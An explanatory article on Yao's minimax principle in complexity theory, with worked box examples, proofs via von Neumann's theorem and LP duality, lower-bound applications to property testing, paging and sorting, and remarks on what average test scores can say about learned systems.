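# Yao's minimax principle: randomized worst-case performance, average-case performance, and what tests of learned systems can show

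## What is being compared when people speak of worst-case and average-case performance?

Yao's minimax principle is a theorem in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. Andrew Yao presented it at a symposium in Providence in the autumn of 1977. The theorem equates two quantities: the lowest expected resource use that an algorithm making random choices can guarantee on its worst input, and the lowest average resource use that an algorithm making no random choices can achieve when inputs are drawn from the hardest possible distribution. Researchers mostly use the theorem to prove that a problem stays hard even for randomized algorithms. It is also relevant to machine-learned systems, because engineers test them by averaging over sample inputs and sometimes need them to behave well on every input.

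"Worst", "average" and "expected" each have more than one meaning in this area. A toy problem helps to keep them apart.

### The table of costs

Suppose someone has hidden a prize in one of three boxes, and an algorithm has to open boxes until it finds the prize. The input x is the box that holds the prize. A deterministic algorithm is one that always takes the same steps on the same input, so here it amounts to a fixed order of opening. Let the cost c(a, x) be the number of boxes that algorithm a opens on input x:

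| Algorithm | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ opens 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a₂ opens 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| a₃ opens 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

(There are three more orders, which change nothing below.) Any problem with finitely many inputs and finitely many deterministic algorithms has a table like this, though it is usually far too big to write out. The entries can be running times, numbers of database queries, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and lower is better in each case.

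The worst-case cost of a₁ is 3, the largest entry in its row. Its average-case cost is undefined without an input distribution, which assigns a probability to each column. If the prize is equally likely to be in any of the three boxes, every row averages 2. If the prize is in box 1 with probability 0.8 and in each of the other boxes with probability 0.1, a₁ averages 1.3, a₂ averages 2.7 and a₃ still averages 2.

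Karp (1991), in *An introduction to randomized algorithms*, defines a randomized algorithm as one that receives a stream of random bits along with its input. Fixing the bits gives a deterministic algorithm, which is a single row of the table, so one can treat a randomized algorithm R as a probability distribution over rows. The University of Waterloo's *Definitions*, a chapter of lecture notes, lists five ways to define a randomized algorithm, treats them as essentially equivalent, and prefers this one for proving lower bounds. In the box problem, an algorithm that picks one of the three rows at random opens two boxes on average in every column. No deterministic algorithm can match that on its worst input, since every order of opening leaves some box until last.

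Written out, the two quantities are:

- worst-case cost of R = the maximum over x of E[c(a, x)], with a drawn from R
- average-case cost of R under D = E[c(a, x)], with a drawn from R and x drawn from D

Terminology varies. The University of Waterloo notes call the first of these the "average cost" and use "worst-case cost" for the largest cost over all inputs and all outcomes of the coins. The gap between the two can be infinite. For example, an algorithm that tosses a coin until the first tail, doing one unit of work for each head, does one unit of work on average, but there is no limit to how much it might do. Below, "worst-case cost" always means the first formula, which averages over the coins and takes the worst input.

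For any fixed R, the average-case cost can't exceed the worst-case cost, because an average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it. The two are equal when D puts all its weight on R's worst column.

### Two places where chance can enter

Steele and Aldous (1992), in *Probability and Algorithms*, separate the study of algorithms that make random choices from the probabilistic analysis of algorithms, in which the data are random and the algorithm may be deterministic. The distinction affects what it means for an algorithm to "fail 1% of the time". If the 1% refers to the algorithm's random choices, it fails with probability 1% on any input, even one chosen by an adversary. If the 1% refers to the random draw of the input, the algorithm fails on inputs with a total probability of 1%, possibly on every run.

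Repeating a randomized algorithm makes failure from unlucky random choices less likely, provided that one can recognise a right answer or take a majority vote. Repetition doesn't help a deterministic algorithm on a bad input, because the algorithm gives the same output every time.

The two kinds of probability are easy to confuse. Brent (1994), in *Uses of Randomness in Computation*, describes how engineers on Earth could check a program in the memory of the Galileo spacecraft over a very slow radio link. They treat the program as a large integer and pick a random prime p between 10⁹ and 2 × 10⁹. The spacecraft divides its copy by p and sends back the remainder, which the engineers compare with the remainder for the correct copy. Brent puts the chance that a corrupted program passes at less than 10⁻⁹, and presents this as an example that needs no assumption about the inputs.

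The figure is about right if the corruption changes the integer by a random amount, since p divides roughly one integer in p. For the worst corruption it is too optimistic. There are about 47 million primes in the range, so a difference that is a multiple of one of them goes undetected with probability 1 in 47 million. In a program of a million bits, the difference could have some 33,000 such prime factors, which raises the probability to about 0.07%. The check is still excellent, since ten independent primes push even this case below 10⁻³¹. But the 10⁻⁹ figure assumes that the corruption is random, whereas the 0.07% relies only on the random choice of prime.

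### The complaint about unknown inputs

Karp (1986), in *Combinatorics, Complexity, and Randomness*, recalls that the founders of linear programming and network flow theory considered an algorithm efficient if it ran fast enough in practice. In 1967 he noticed that the standard algorithm for certain network flow problems ran very slowly on contrived examples. Jack Edmonds, who had reached very similar results, called an algorithm good if its running time stays below some polynomial in the size of the input. This worst-case standard covers every input, so an algorithm can fail it because of inputs that nobody ever meets. By 1975 Karp had moved away from the worst-case view and was analysing algorithms on random inputs.

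In its simplest form, quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes the first item of a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and then treats each part in the same way. Steele and Aldous assume that all orderings of the n items are equally likely. The first item is then equally likely to have any rank, and the expected number of comparisons grows like 2n ln n. On a list that is already sorted, each split removes only one item, and the count is n(n − 1)/2. For a thousand items, that is about 11,000 comparisons on average against 499,500 on the sorted list. Sorted lists are not unusual, so the average is a good guide only if the assumption about the orderings is realistic.

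Yao's *Probabilistic computations* (1977) described two approaches to expected running time. In the distributional approach, one assumes a distribution over inputs and looks for an algorithm that is fast under it. Yao reported the common objection that the true distribution is often unknown. In the randomized approach, for which he credited Rabin's *Probabilistic algorithms* (1976), the algorithm tosses coins.

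Random choices within the algorithm seem to answer the objection because they can replace the assumption about inputs. If quicksort splits on a randomly chosen item instead of the first one, that item is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the order of the list. The same calculation therefore gives the same 11,000 comparisons. The average is now over the algorithm's random choices and holds for each list, including the sorted one, so nobody has to know where the lists come from.

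Brent gives an example in which randomization provably helps. A network of N = 2^d processors is wired as a d-dimensional cube, and each processor has a message to deliver to a different processor. Borodin and Hopcroft proved that any deterministic scheme that chooses a message's route only from its start and destination needs on the order of √(N/d³) steps for some pattern of destinations, which grows exponentially with d. Valiant proposed sending each message first to a random processor and then to its destination. He and Brebner proved that the expected time is then below 15d steps for every pattern.

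Each approach also gives a measure of how hard the problem itself is. In Brent's paraphrase, Yao's randomized complexity is how long the best randomized algorithm takes on its worst input, and his distributional complexity is the average time that a good deterministic algorithm can always guarantee if its designer knows the distribution. Yao's theorem says that the two are equal. They describe the best that any algorithm could do, not how long a particular program takes. For example, quicksort with the first item as its splitting point needs 499,500 comparisons on a sorted list of a thousand items, however well the best sorting algorithm does.

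### Las Vegas and Monte Carlo

A randomized algorithm's coin flips can make its running time or its answer uncertain. Babai (1979), in *Monte-Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing*, proposed the name "Las Vegas" for algorithms that never give a wrong answer. His version returns either the correct result or, with probability below one half, a question mark. Later writers, including Brent, use the name for algorithms that are always right and whose running time alone is random. Each kind can be converted into the other. Rerunning Babai's kind until it gives a real answer takes fewer than two runs on average. An algorithm of the later kind can be stopped at twice its expected time and made to return a question mark, which happens at most half the time. Quicksort with random splitting is a Las Vegas algorithm in the later sense.

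A Monte Carlo algorithm works within a fixed budget and may be wrong. The classic example is testing whether a number n is prime. If n is prime, then x^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n for every x from 1 to n − 1, so one could pick x at random and call n composite if the remainder is anything else. For most composite numbers, this test detects that they are composite at least half the time. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. They pass for every x that shares no factor with them, which is nearly every x if all their prime factors are large. So a randomized algorithm can still have inputs on which it almost always fails. According to Brent, Rabin's refinement of the test wrongly passes each composite number with probability below 1/4. Ten repetitions bring that below one in a million.

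Las Vegas and Monte Carlo algorithms lead to different tables. For Las Vegas algorithms, the rows are the deterministic algorithms that are right on every input, and the entries are running times. For Monte Carlo algorithms, the rows are all the deterministic algorithms that stay within the budget, including those that make errors, and an entry is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Yao's original theorem concerned the average cost of algorithms with zero error, according to the University of Waterloo's *Minimax Principle*, another chapter of the same lecture notes. The table of errors is usually the relevant one for learned systems.

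### A learned system as a row

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. A neural network, for example, computes its output from the input and a long list of numbers called weights, which are set by training. Once the weights are fixed, a network that uses no randomness to produce its output is a deterministic algorithm and corresponds to one row of the table.

Language models usually add randomness when they choose their output. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the network computes a probability for every possible choice, and software draws one at random. Such a system is a distribution over rows, and fixing the seed of the random number generator picks out one of them. Training normally uses random numbers too, such as for the starting weights and the order of the data, but these are drawn once, before anyone uses the model. If the resulting weights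 do badly on some input, they will keep doing badly on it, even if most other training runs would have produced weights that handle it well.

The columns are the inputs the system may receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of exactly 100 tokens. That number is finite, so the table exists in principle, but no one will ever read a whole row.

Evaluators instead draw cases from a test distribution, run the system on them and average the results. This estimates the system's average-case cost under that distribution, and a fairly small number of cases can be enough. Steele and Aldous point out that an opinion poll of about 2,500 randomly chosen people is accurate to within two percentage points at least 95% of the time, and that the sample size needed depends on the precision wanted, not on the size of the population. The same arithmetic applies to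 2,500 independently drawn test cases, whether the system has a thousand possible inputs or 10⁴⁷⁰.

The resulting score mixes the two sources of chance. An error rate of 1% could come from a system that errs on 1% of runs for every prompt, or from one that always errs on 1% of the prompts. Running each test case many times would distinguish these possibilities for the cases in the sample. The score also measures one system under one distribution, whereas both sides of Yao's equality concern the best performance achievable within a class of algorithms.

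Some uses call for more than a good average. A filter that has to block every request for instructions to make a nerve agent will face people who search for a wording that gets through. Its owner would therefore like an input-universal guarantee, which is a stated bound on the cost that holds for every allowed input. Yao's theorem equates a worst-case quantity with an average-case quantity. Whether a good enough test score can stand in for such a guarantee depends on which quantities these are and when the equality holds.

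## What does the theorem say, and why is it true?

Yao's theorem applies when the table of costs has finitely many rows and columns. (Infinite sets of algorithms or inputs need extra conditions, which come later.) As before, R is a randomized algorithm and D is an input distribution. Three averages need short names:

- c(R, x) is the expected cost of R on the single input x. Only the coins are random.
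- c(a, D) is the average cost of the deterministic algorithm a when the input comes from D. Only the input is random.
- c(R, D) is the average when both are random.

Yao's equality is then:

**min over R of [ max over x of c(R, x) ] = max over D of [ min over a of c(a, D) ]**

### The two sides in words

The left side is the smallest worst-case expected cost that any randomized algorithm can have. A designer chooses a randomized algorithm R, and an adversary who knows R picks the input on which its expected cost is highest. The designer therefore chooses R to make that highest cost as low as possible.

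On the right, the adversary goes first and announces an input distribution D. The designer, who now knows D, picks the deterministic algorithm with the lowest average cost under it. The adversary chooses D to make this lowest average as high as possible, and such a D is called a hardest distribution.

In both cases the second player knows the first player's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the adversary in the box problem could see which opening order the coins had selected, it would always put the prize in the last box, and the designer would always open three boxes. If the designer could see which box the adversary had drawn, it would always open just one.

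*Distributional Complexity, Yao's Principle* (Bun, 2019) describes the two sides as versions of one game that differ only in who must announce a strategy first. By the theorem, the designer does equally well in both versions, even though the designer goes first on the left and going first looks like a disadvantage. Their common value is called the game value.

### Three boxes, with and without a lock

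Here is the table for the box problem again, with each row's worst entry and its average under the uniform distribution, which makes all three boxes equally likely:

| Algorithm | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 | Worst | Uniform average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ opens 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| a₂ opens 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| a₃ opens 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
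| One of these at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The random algorithm averages 2 on every input, so the left side of the equality is at most 2. Under the uniform distribution, no order averages less than 2, so the right side is at least 2. The right side cannot exceed the left (proved below), so both equal 2.

The three orders missing from the table don't affect this, because a uniformly placed prize is equally likely to turn up first, second or third in any order. They do give the designer more ways to reach 2. For example, if a fair coin decides between the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, the expected number of boxes opened is 2 wherever the prize is. The adversary can reach 2 only by making all three boxes equally likely. If the boxes have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃, opening them in that order takes p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ = 2 − (p₁ − p₃) openings on average, which is below 2 unless all three probabilities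 are the same.

In the n-box example from Northwestern University's lecture notes *Lower Bounds for Randomized Alg*, searching in any fixed order takes n openings in the worst case, while searching in a random order takes (n + 1)/2 on average. For a hundred boxes, those figures are 100 and 50.5.

The equality still doesn't carry over to a single algorithm: a₁ has the best possible uniform average, 2, and a worst-case cost of 3.

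This example is so symmetric that the equality might look like a consequence of the symmetry. So suppose that box 3 is locked and the key is in box 2. Only three orders remain:

| Algorithm | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| opens 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| opens 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| opens 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Uniform distributions no longer give matching bounds. Picking one of the three orders uniformly at random gives an upper bound of 8/3, the average number of boxes opened when the prize is in box 3. Placing the prize uniformly at random gives a lower bound of 2, because every order then opens 2 boxes on average.

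Better choices by both players close the gap. If the designer uses the order 1, 2, 3 with probability 1/3 and 2, 3, 1 with probability 2/3, the expected cost is 7/3 for box 1, 4/3 for box 2 and 7/3 for box 3. If the adversary uses box 1 with probability 1/3 and box 3 with probability 2/3, the three orders have expected costs of 7/3, 8/3 and 7/3. The designer can therefore keep the expected cost to at most 7/3, and the adversary can keep it to at least 7/3, so the game value is 7/3.

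### The easy direction

The claim that the right side never exceeds the left takes three lines. For any randomized algorithm R and any input distribution D:

1. max over x of c(R, x) ≥ c(R, D), because a maximum is at least as large as any average of the same numbers.
2. c(R, D) is the same whether one averages over the coins first or over the inputs first, because both are the same finite sum in a different order.
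3. c(R, D) ≥ min over a of c(a, D), because an average is at least as large as the smallest number in it.

The worst-case cost of R is therefore at least the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm under D. This holds for every R and D, including the best R and the hardest D, which gives one half of Yao's equality.

Proving this inequality doesn't require game theory, though *von Neumann minimax theorem, Yao's minimax Principle, Ellipsoid Algorithm* (He, 2005) derives it from von Neumann's theorem and calls it "Yao's minimax principle". The University of Waterloo notes reject using that name for the inequality alone, which they call the easy, perhaps even trivial, direction of the principle.

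Bun proves the easy direction for algorithms that may make errors. Suppose a randomized algorithm is right with probability at least 1 − ε on every input, and therefore also on an input drawn from D. That probability is an average over the possible coin sequences, so at least one sequence does as well as the average. Fixing the coins to that sequence gives a deterministic algorithm that is right with probability at least 1 − ε on an input drawn from D. Bun remarks that the argument appears to lose something, since it starts from a guarantee for every input and ends with a single good coin sequence for one distribution.

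For most choices of R and D, at least one inequality in the chain is strict. In the locked-box problem, the designer's best R and the uniform D give 7/3 ≥ 2 ≥ 2. The loss is all in line 1, because the uniform distribution puts probability on box 2, where R does better than its worst case. With the adversary's best D instead, the chain is 7/3 ≥ 7/3 ≥ 7/3.

In general, line 1 is an equality exactly when D gives positive probability only to inputs on which R has its highest expected cost. Line 3 is an equality exactly when R gives positive probability only to algorithms that have the lowest average cost under D. He derives both conditions from complementary slackness, a principle of linear programming, and notes that any pair R, D that satisfies them is optimal for both players. These conditions explain why the adversary leaves box 2 empty and the designer never uses the order 2, 1, 3. Anyone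 who has guessed a good R and a good D can also use them to verify the guess by checking rows and columns.

### Why the second player needs no coins

The easy direction doesn't establish that a matching pair always exists, and without randomization there often isn't one. In the unlocked box problem, a designer who must announce a fixed order opens three boxes in the worst case, while one who learns the prize's location before choosing the order opens only one.

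Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin make this comparison for game trees, where an algorithm must work out which player wins by reading the results at the tree's n end positions. Every deterministic algorithm has to read all n results on some tree. But for each tree, there is an algorithm that needs only about √n of them because it happens to look in the right places. When the algorithm and the tree can both be chosen at random, the two orders of play give the same expected number of reads, which is at most about n^0.793.

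The tool for the general case is von Neumann's minimax theorem about zero-sum games, which are games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In this case the designer picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and the designer pays the adversary the entry c(a, x). A choice of a single row or column is a pure strategy, and a probability distribution over such choices is a mixed strategy. The minimax theorem is:

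**min over R of [ max over D of c(R, D) ] = max over D of [ min over R of c(R, D) ]**

This is nearly Yao's equality, except that both players randomize on each side of the equation. The player who moves second gains nothing by randomizing. Suppose the designer of the unlocked problem announces a fair coin toss between a₁ and a₂. The expected cost is then 2 if the prize is in box 1, 1.5 if it is in box 2 and 2.5 if it is in box 3. An adversary who randomizes gets a weighted average of these costs, which cannot exceed 2.5, and putting the prize in box 3 achieves 2.5 without randomizing. So the adversary always has a best response that is a single input, and "max over D" on the left can become "max over x".

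The same reasoning applies to a designer who moves second. Once D is known, each deterministic algorithm has a fixed average cost, and a mixture of algorithms can't beat the best of them. So "min over R" on the right becomes "min over a". The player who moves first needs randomness, because the opponent will exploit any predictable choice.

### Two linear programs

A linear program is a problem of minimizing or maximizing a linear expression subject to linear constraints. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) puts the minimax problem in this form by using the fact that the maximum of several numbers is the smallest number t that is at least as large as each of them.

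For the unlocked boxes, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the probabilities with which the designer uses a₁, a₂ and a₃. The designer's program is to minimise t subject to:

- r₁ + 3r₂ + 2r₃ ≤ t (prize in box 1)
- 2r₁ + r₂ + 3r₃ ≤ t (prize in box 2)
- 3r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃ ≤ t (prize in box 3)
- r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 1, with no rᵢ negative

Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the probabilities with which the adversary uses the three boxes. The adversary's program is to maximise s subject to:

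- d₁ + 2d₂ + 3d₃ ≥ s (designer uses a₁)
- 3d₁ + d₂ + 2d₃ ≥ s (designer uses a₂)
- 2d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ ≥ s (designer uses a₃)
- d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 1, with no dᵢ negative

The coefficients in the designer's program come from the columns of the table, and those in the adversary's program come from the rows. Each constraint in one program also corresponds to a variable in the other, so the two programs are duals.

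These two are easy to solve by hand. Adding the designer's three inequalities gives 6(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) ≤ 3t, and since the probabilities sum to 1, t is at least 2. Setting each probability to 1/3 achieves t = 2. Adding the adversary's inequalities in the same way shows that s is at most 2, and equal probabilities achieve that too.

The proof for an arbitrary table requires the strong duality theorem: if each of two dual programs has a solution that satisfies its constraints, their optimal values are equal. The condition always holds here, because the designer can choose any probabilities and a large enough t, and the adversary can choose any probabilities and a small enough s. So the smallest t equals the largest s, which is Yao's equality.

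### A proof from scratch

Bun puts "proof" in quotation marks when he argues this way, because strong duality is itself a deep result. Loomis gave a short argument that avoids strong duality. Von Stengel calls it his favourite proof of the minimax theorem and thinks it should be in the standard textbooks, though few people know it.

Let v be the left side of the equality and u the right side, and let R\* and D\* be choices that achieve them. The easy direction gives u ≤ v, so we still need to show that v ≤ u. We use induction on the number of rows plus the number of columns. If the table has one row and one column, both sides equal its single entry. Now assume the theorem holds for every smaller table.

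By definition, R\* has expected cost at most v on every input, and every algorithm has average cost at least u under D\*. Suppose first that both bounds hold with equality for every input and every algorithm. Then averaging over the inputs gives c(R\*, D\*) = v, and averaging over the algorithms gives c(R\*, D\*) = u, so u = v.

Otherwise there is some slack. If it is in a column, R\* costs strictly less than v on some input x₀. (If it is in a row, the same argument works with the players swapped.) We delete the column x₀. By assumption, the smaller table has a game value, w. Removing one of the adversary's options can't raise what the adversary can guarantee, so w ≤ u.

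Suppose that w were less than v. The smaller table has a randomized algorithm R′ that costs at most w on all the remaining inputs. Let the designer use R′ with a small probability δ and R\* the rest of the time:

- On each remaining input, the expected cost is at most (1 − δ)v + δw, which is less than v.
- On x₀, R\* already costs less than v, so if δ is small enough the mixture does too.

The mixture therefore has a worst-case cost below v. This is impossible, because v is the lowest worst-case cost of any randomized algorithm. Hence w ≥ v. Since we also have w ≤ u ≤ v, it follows that u = v, which completes the proof.

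The locked boxes illustrate the induction. The designer's best algorithm averages 7/3 on boxes 1 and 3 but only 4/3 on box 2, so we can remove column 2. The order 2, 1, 3 then averages 8/3 under the adversary's best distribution, which is more than 7/3, so we can remove that row too. This leaves a table with rows (1, 3) and (3, 2), in which neither player has any slack and the value is still 7/3.

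The proof uses randomization in the step that mixes R′ with R\*. A designer restricted to single rows couldn't form that mixture, so the proof would stop there. It has to stop in that case because of the gap between 1 and 3 in the unlocked problem.

The theorem holds whatever the rows are, as long as both sides use the same ones. Locking box 3 removed some algorithms and raised both sides from 2 to 7/3. The value of a game therefore depends on which algorithms and inputs are allowed. The proof gives no practical way to find the hardest distribution when the table is extremely large.

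### The version for errors

Researchers often state the principle for algorithms that have a fixed budget and may be wrong. de Graaf and de Wolf, in *On Quantum Versions of the Yao Principle*, define two quantities for a given error rate ε:

- R_ε is the smallest budget with which some randomized algorithm is right with probability at least 1 − ε on every input.
- D_ε(μ) is the smallest budget with which some deterministic algorithm is right on inputs of total probability at least 1 − ε under the input distribution μ.

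In this form, Yao's principle is that R_ε equals the maximum of D_ε(μ) over all μ.

It follows from the equality above. For a fixed budget b, the theorem applied to the Monte Carlo table of errors equates the lowest worst-case error rate of any randomized algorithm within the budget with the error rate of the best deterministic algorithm within the budget under the hardest distribution. If one of these is at most ε, so is the other. This is true for every b, so the smallest budget that keeps the error rate at or below ε is the same for both.

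In the unlocked problem, suppose the algorithm may open only two boxes and fails if it hasn't found the prize. Each deterministic algorithm leaves one box closed, so it fails with probability 1/3 under the uniform distribution. A randomized algorithm that leaves a random box closed fails with probability 1/3 wherever the prize is. A budget of two boxes is therefore enough on both sides of the theorem if the permitted error rate is 1/3, but both sides need three boxes if it is 0.3.

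The hardest distribution in this version is defined for a particular budget. Changing the budget changes the table, so a different distribution may be the hardest.

### Von Neumann and Wald

Von Neumann first proved the minimax theorem in 1928, and later said that without it "there could be no theory of games" (quoted in Baez, *Game Theory (Part 20)*). The connection to linear programming came afterwards. According to Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), von Neumann did not yet see the theorem as a result about linear inequalities in 1928, and the proof he published in 1944 was completely different.

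Von Stengel recounts that in October 1947 George Dantzig explained his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and the minimax theorem were equivalent. Deriving the minimax theorem from duality is straightforward, and Yao's theorem needs only this direction. Von Stengel points out a gap in Dantzig's 1951 proof of the reverse, which had become the standard one, and repairs it.

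Statisticians had their own version well before Yao. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, interpreted a statistical decision problem as a zero-sum game in von Neumann's sense. In the account of Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game*, the players are nature, which determines the random process that produces the data, and the statistician, who chooses a rule for turning data into decisions. The terms correspond as follows:

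| Algorithms | Zero-sum game | Statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deterministic algorithm | pure strategy of the designer | decision rule |
| randomized algorithm | mixed strategy of the designer | randomized decision rule |
| input | pure strategy of the adversary | state of nature |
| input distribution | mixed strategy of the adversary | prior distribution |
| cost c(a, x) | payment to the adversary | risk (expected loss) |
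| hardest distribution | optimal mixed strategy of the adversary | least favourable distribution |

One difference is that an entry in the statistician's table is already an average, because the data vary by chance even when the state of nature is fixed.

A University of St Andrews biography of Wald traces the least favourable distribution to his first paper on decision problems, and mentions disagreement about how much his work owed to von Neumann's 1928 work. De Graaf and de Wolf credit Yao as the first to interpret the minimax theorem in computational terms.

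According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution*, statisticians usually look for the decision rule that protects them against the largest loss, which is the designer's side of the equality. Complexity theorists mostly work on the adversary's side, because a single hard distribution gives a lower bound for every randomized algorithm, and deterministic algorithms are usually easier to analyse.

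## How does one hard distribution show that no randomized algorithm can do better?

The easy direction of Yao's principle lets a prover establish a lower bound on the cost of every randomized algorithm by analyzing only deterministic algorithms. The prover picks an input distribution D and shows that every deterministic algorithm has an average cost of at least b under D. Every randomized algorithm then has an input on which its expected cost is at least b.

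The prover needs only one distribution D and may choose any, but the bound must hold for every deterministic algorithm, including those designed with D in mind. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (2026), which uses the method for matrix computations, describes the practical benefit of fixing D, which is that one can then treat the algorithm as deterministic and concentrate on what its queries can reveal.

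### A string of ones

Raskhodnikova's *Sublinear Algorithms Lecture 5* gives a small example. An algorithm has to decide whether a long string of bits is all 1s or has 0s in at least 1% of its positions. Any answer is acceptable for strings in between. The algorithm must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every string, and we measure its performance by the number of bits it reads.

The prover divides the string into 100 equal blocks and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the string is all 1s. On tails, one block chosen at random contains only 0s and the rest of the string is 1s. Now take any deterministic algorithm that reads at most 33 bits:

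1. If it sees only 1s, it has to answer "all 1s". Otherwise it is wrong on the all-ones string, which has probability 1/2.
2. It may choose each position in the light of earlier answers. But while those answers are all 1, a deterministic algorithm always makes the same choices, so it reads a fixed set of positions in at most 33 blocks.
3. If the 0s are in one of the other blocks, of which there are at least 67, it sees only 1s and answers wrongly. The probability of this is at least 1/2 × 67/100 = 0.335.

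Since 0.335 is more than 1/3, no randomized algorithm that reads 33 bits can meet the requirement either. Reading 110 random positions is enough, because a string whose bits are 1% 0s then goes undetected with probability at most 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 0.331. The smallest number of bits that is enough is therefore between 34 and 110.

Both halves of the distribution are needed. Without the all-ones string, an algorithm could always answer "has 0s" and be right. If the 0s were always in the same block, it could answer correctly by reading one bit there.

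### The paging bound

A computer has a small fast memory, the cache, with room for k pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, there is a page fault: the computer has to fetch the page and evict another one to make room. An online algorithm decides which page to evict without knowing future requests. Its competitive ratio compares its faults with those of an optimal offline algorithm, which knows the whole sequence in advance. In the definition used by *Competitive Paging Algorithms*, a randomized online algorithm is c-competitive if there is a constant a such that, on every request sequence,

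expected online faults ≤ c × (optimal offline faults) + a.

The expectation is over the algorithm's coins, and the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it chooses the sequence without seeing them.

No deterministic algorithm can have a ratio below k. If there are k + 1 pages, the adversary can work out which page is missing from the cache and request it, so every request causes a fault. An offline algorithm that always evicts the page whose next request is furthest away has at most one fault in every k requests.

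If the algorithm is randomized, an oblivious adversary can't tell which page is missing from the cache. To prove the lower bound, we draw each request uniformly and independently from the k + 1 pages.

At any moment, a deterministic online algorithm's cache lacks at least one of the k + 1 pages. The next request is independent of everything so far, so it is for a missing page with probability at least 1/(k + 1). Over n requests, the expected number of faults is therefore at least n/(k + 1), whatever the eviction rule.

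We divide the sequence into phases, each ending just before the request for a (k + 1)th different page. A complete phase uses k of the pages and leaves out exactly one. An offline algorithm can evict that page at the start of the phase and then have no more faults until the next phase begins, so it has at most one fault per phase.

**Length of a phase.** This is the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every member of a set. The first request of a phase supplies one page. Once j different pages have appeared, the next request is for a new one with probability (k + 1 − j)/(k + 1), so the expected wait is (k + 1)/(k + 1 − j) requests. Adding up the waits for j = 1 to k gives the expected distance from the start of one phase to the start of the next:

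(k + 1) × (1/k + 1/(k − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1) = (k + 1)H_k

Here H_k is the kth harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is roughly the natural logarithm of k.

An average phase therefore has (k + 1)H_k requests, and an online algorithm faults on at least one in k + 1 of them, so it has at least H_k faults for each offline fault. For k = 4, a phase averages about 10.42 requests, an online algorithm faults on at least a fifth of them, and the ratio is at least 25/12, or about 2.08.

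The competitive ratio compares two costs, so one more step is needed to reach randomized algorithms. Suppose some randomized algorithm is c-competitive. Its inequality holds for every sequence and therefore also on average over random sequences of length n. The left side averages at least n/(k + 1), because that is true for every setting of the coins. On the right, the average number of offline faults is at most n/((k + 1)H_k) plus a constant. When n is large the constants stop mattering, and c must be at least H_k. (In terms of the table of costs, each entry is the number of online faults minus c times the number of offline faults. Using a difference avoids having to average ratios.)

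For k = 100, the bound is 5.19, whereas a deterministic algorithm can't get below 100. The marking algorithm shows that randomization really does help this much when there are k + 1 pages, so the gap isn't the result of a poorly chosen distribution. The algorithm marks each page when the program requests it, evicts a random unmarked page when it needs room, and clears the old marks at the start of each phase. The first request of a phase always causes a fault. After that, the missing page is equally likely to be any of the k unmarked ones, so the next request for an unmarked page causes a fault with probability 1/k, the one after that with probability 1/(k − 1), and so on down to 1/2. The expected number of faults per phase is therefore H_k, which matches the lower bound. For more than k + 1 pages, *Competitive Paging Algorithms* proves only an upper bound of 2H_k on this algorithm's ratio,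 and gives a case with k = 2 and four pages where the ratio is 2 instead of H₂ = 1.5.

That work proves the lower bound without Yao's principle, and credits Raghavan with a proof that uses it. Its adversary simulates the algorithm on all possible coin tosses, tracks how likely each page is to be missing, and uses those probabilities to build a bad sequence for that particular algorithm. With Yao's principle, one distribution works against every algorithm, so the proof needs no simulation.

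The same argument appears in work on language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, so when memory is limited, an algorithm must choose which experts to keep loaded. *Cache Management for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) models this as paging with layers. It draws each request uniformly from the current layer's pages, treats the algorithm as deterministic, and uses a version of the coupon collector problem with several collectors. If the number of layers or the number of pages per layer stays bounded, the competitive ratio must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the cache size.

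### Sorting and symmetry

We can measure a sorting algorithm's performance by the number of comparisons it makes between items. A deterministic comparison sort can be drawn as a binary tree in which each comparison is a fork and each of the n! orderings of n distinct items leads to a different end point. If all orderings are equally likely, the algorithm's average number of comparisons is the average depth of these end points, which is at least log₂(n!). By the easy direction of Yao's principle, every randomized comparison sort therefore has an input on which it averages at least log₂(n!) comparisons.

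For a thousand items, the lower bound is about 8,530 comparisons. Quicksort with random splitting averages about 11,000 on every list, so no comparison sort can improve on its worst-case expected number of comparisons by more than about 22%.

Symmetry explains why the uniform distribution was the right choice. Suppose D is a hardest distribution over orderings. Shuffling the positions of every input in some fixed way gives another distribution that is just as hard, because an algorithm that knows the shuffle can undo it. If the shuffle is instead chosen at random and hidden, the algorithm can't do better than it would if it knew the shuffle, so the problem is at least as hard as before. A random shuffle makes all orderings equally likely, whatever D was, so the uniform distribution is also a hardest distribution.

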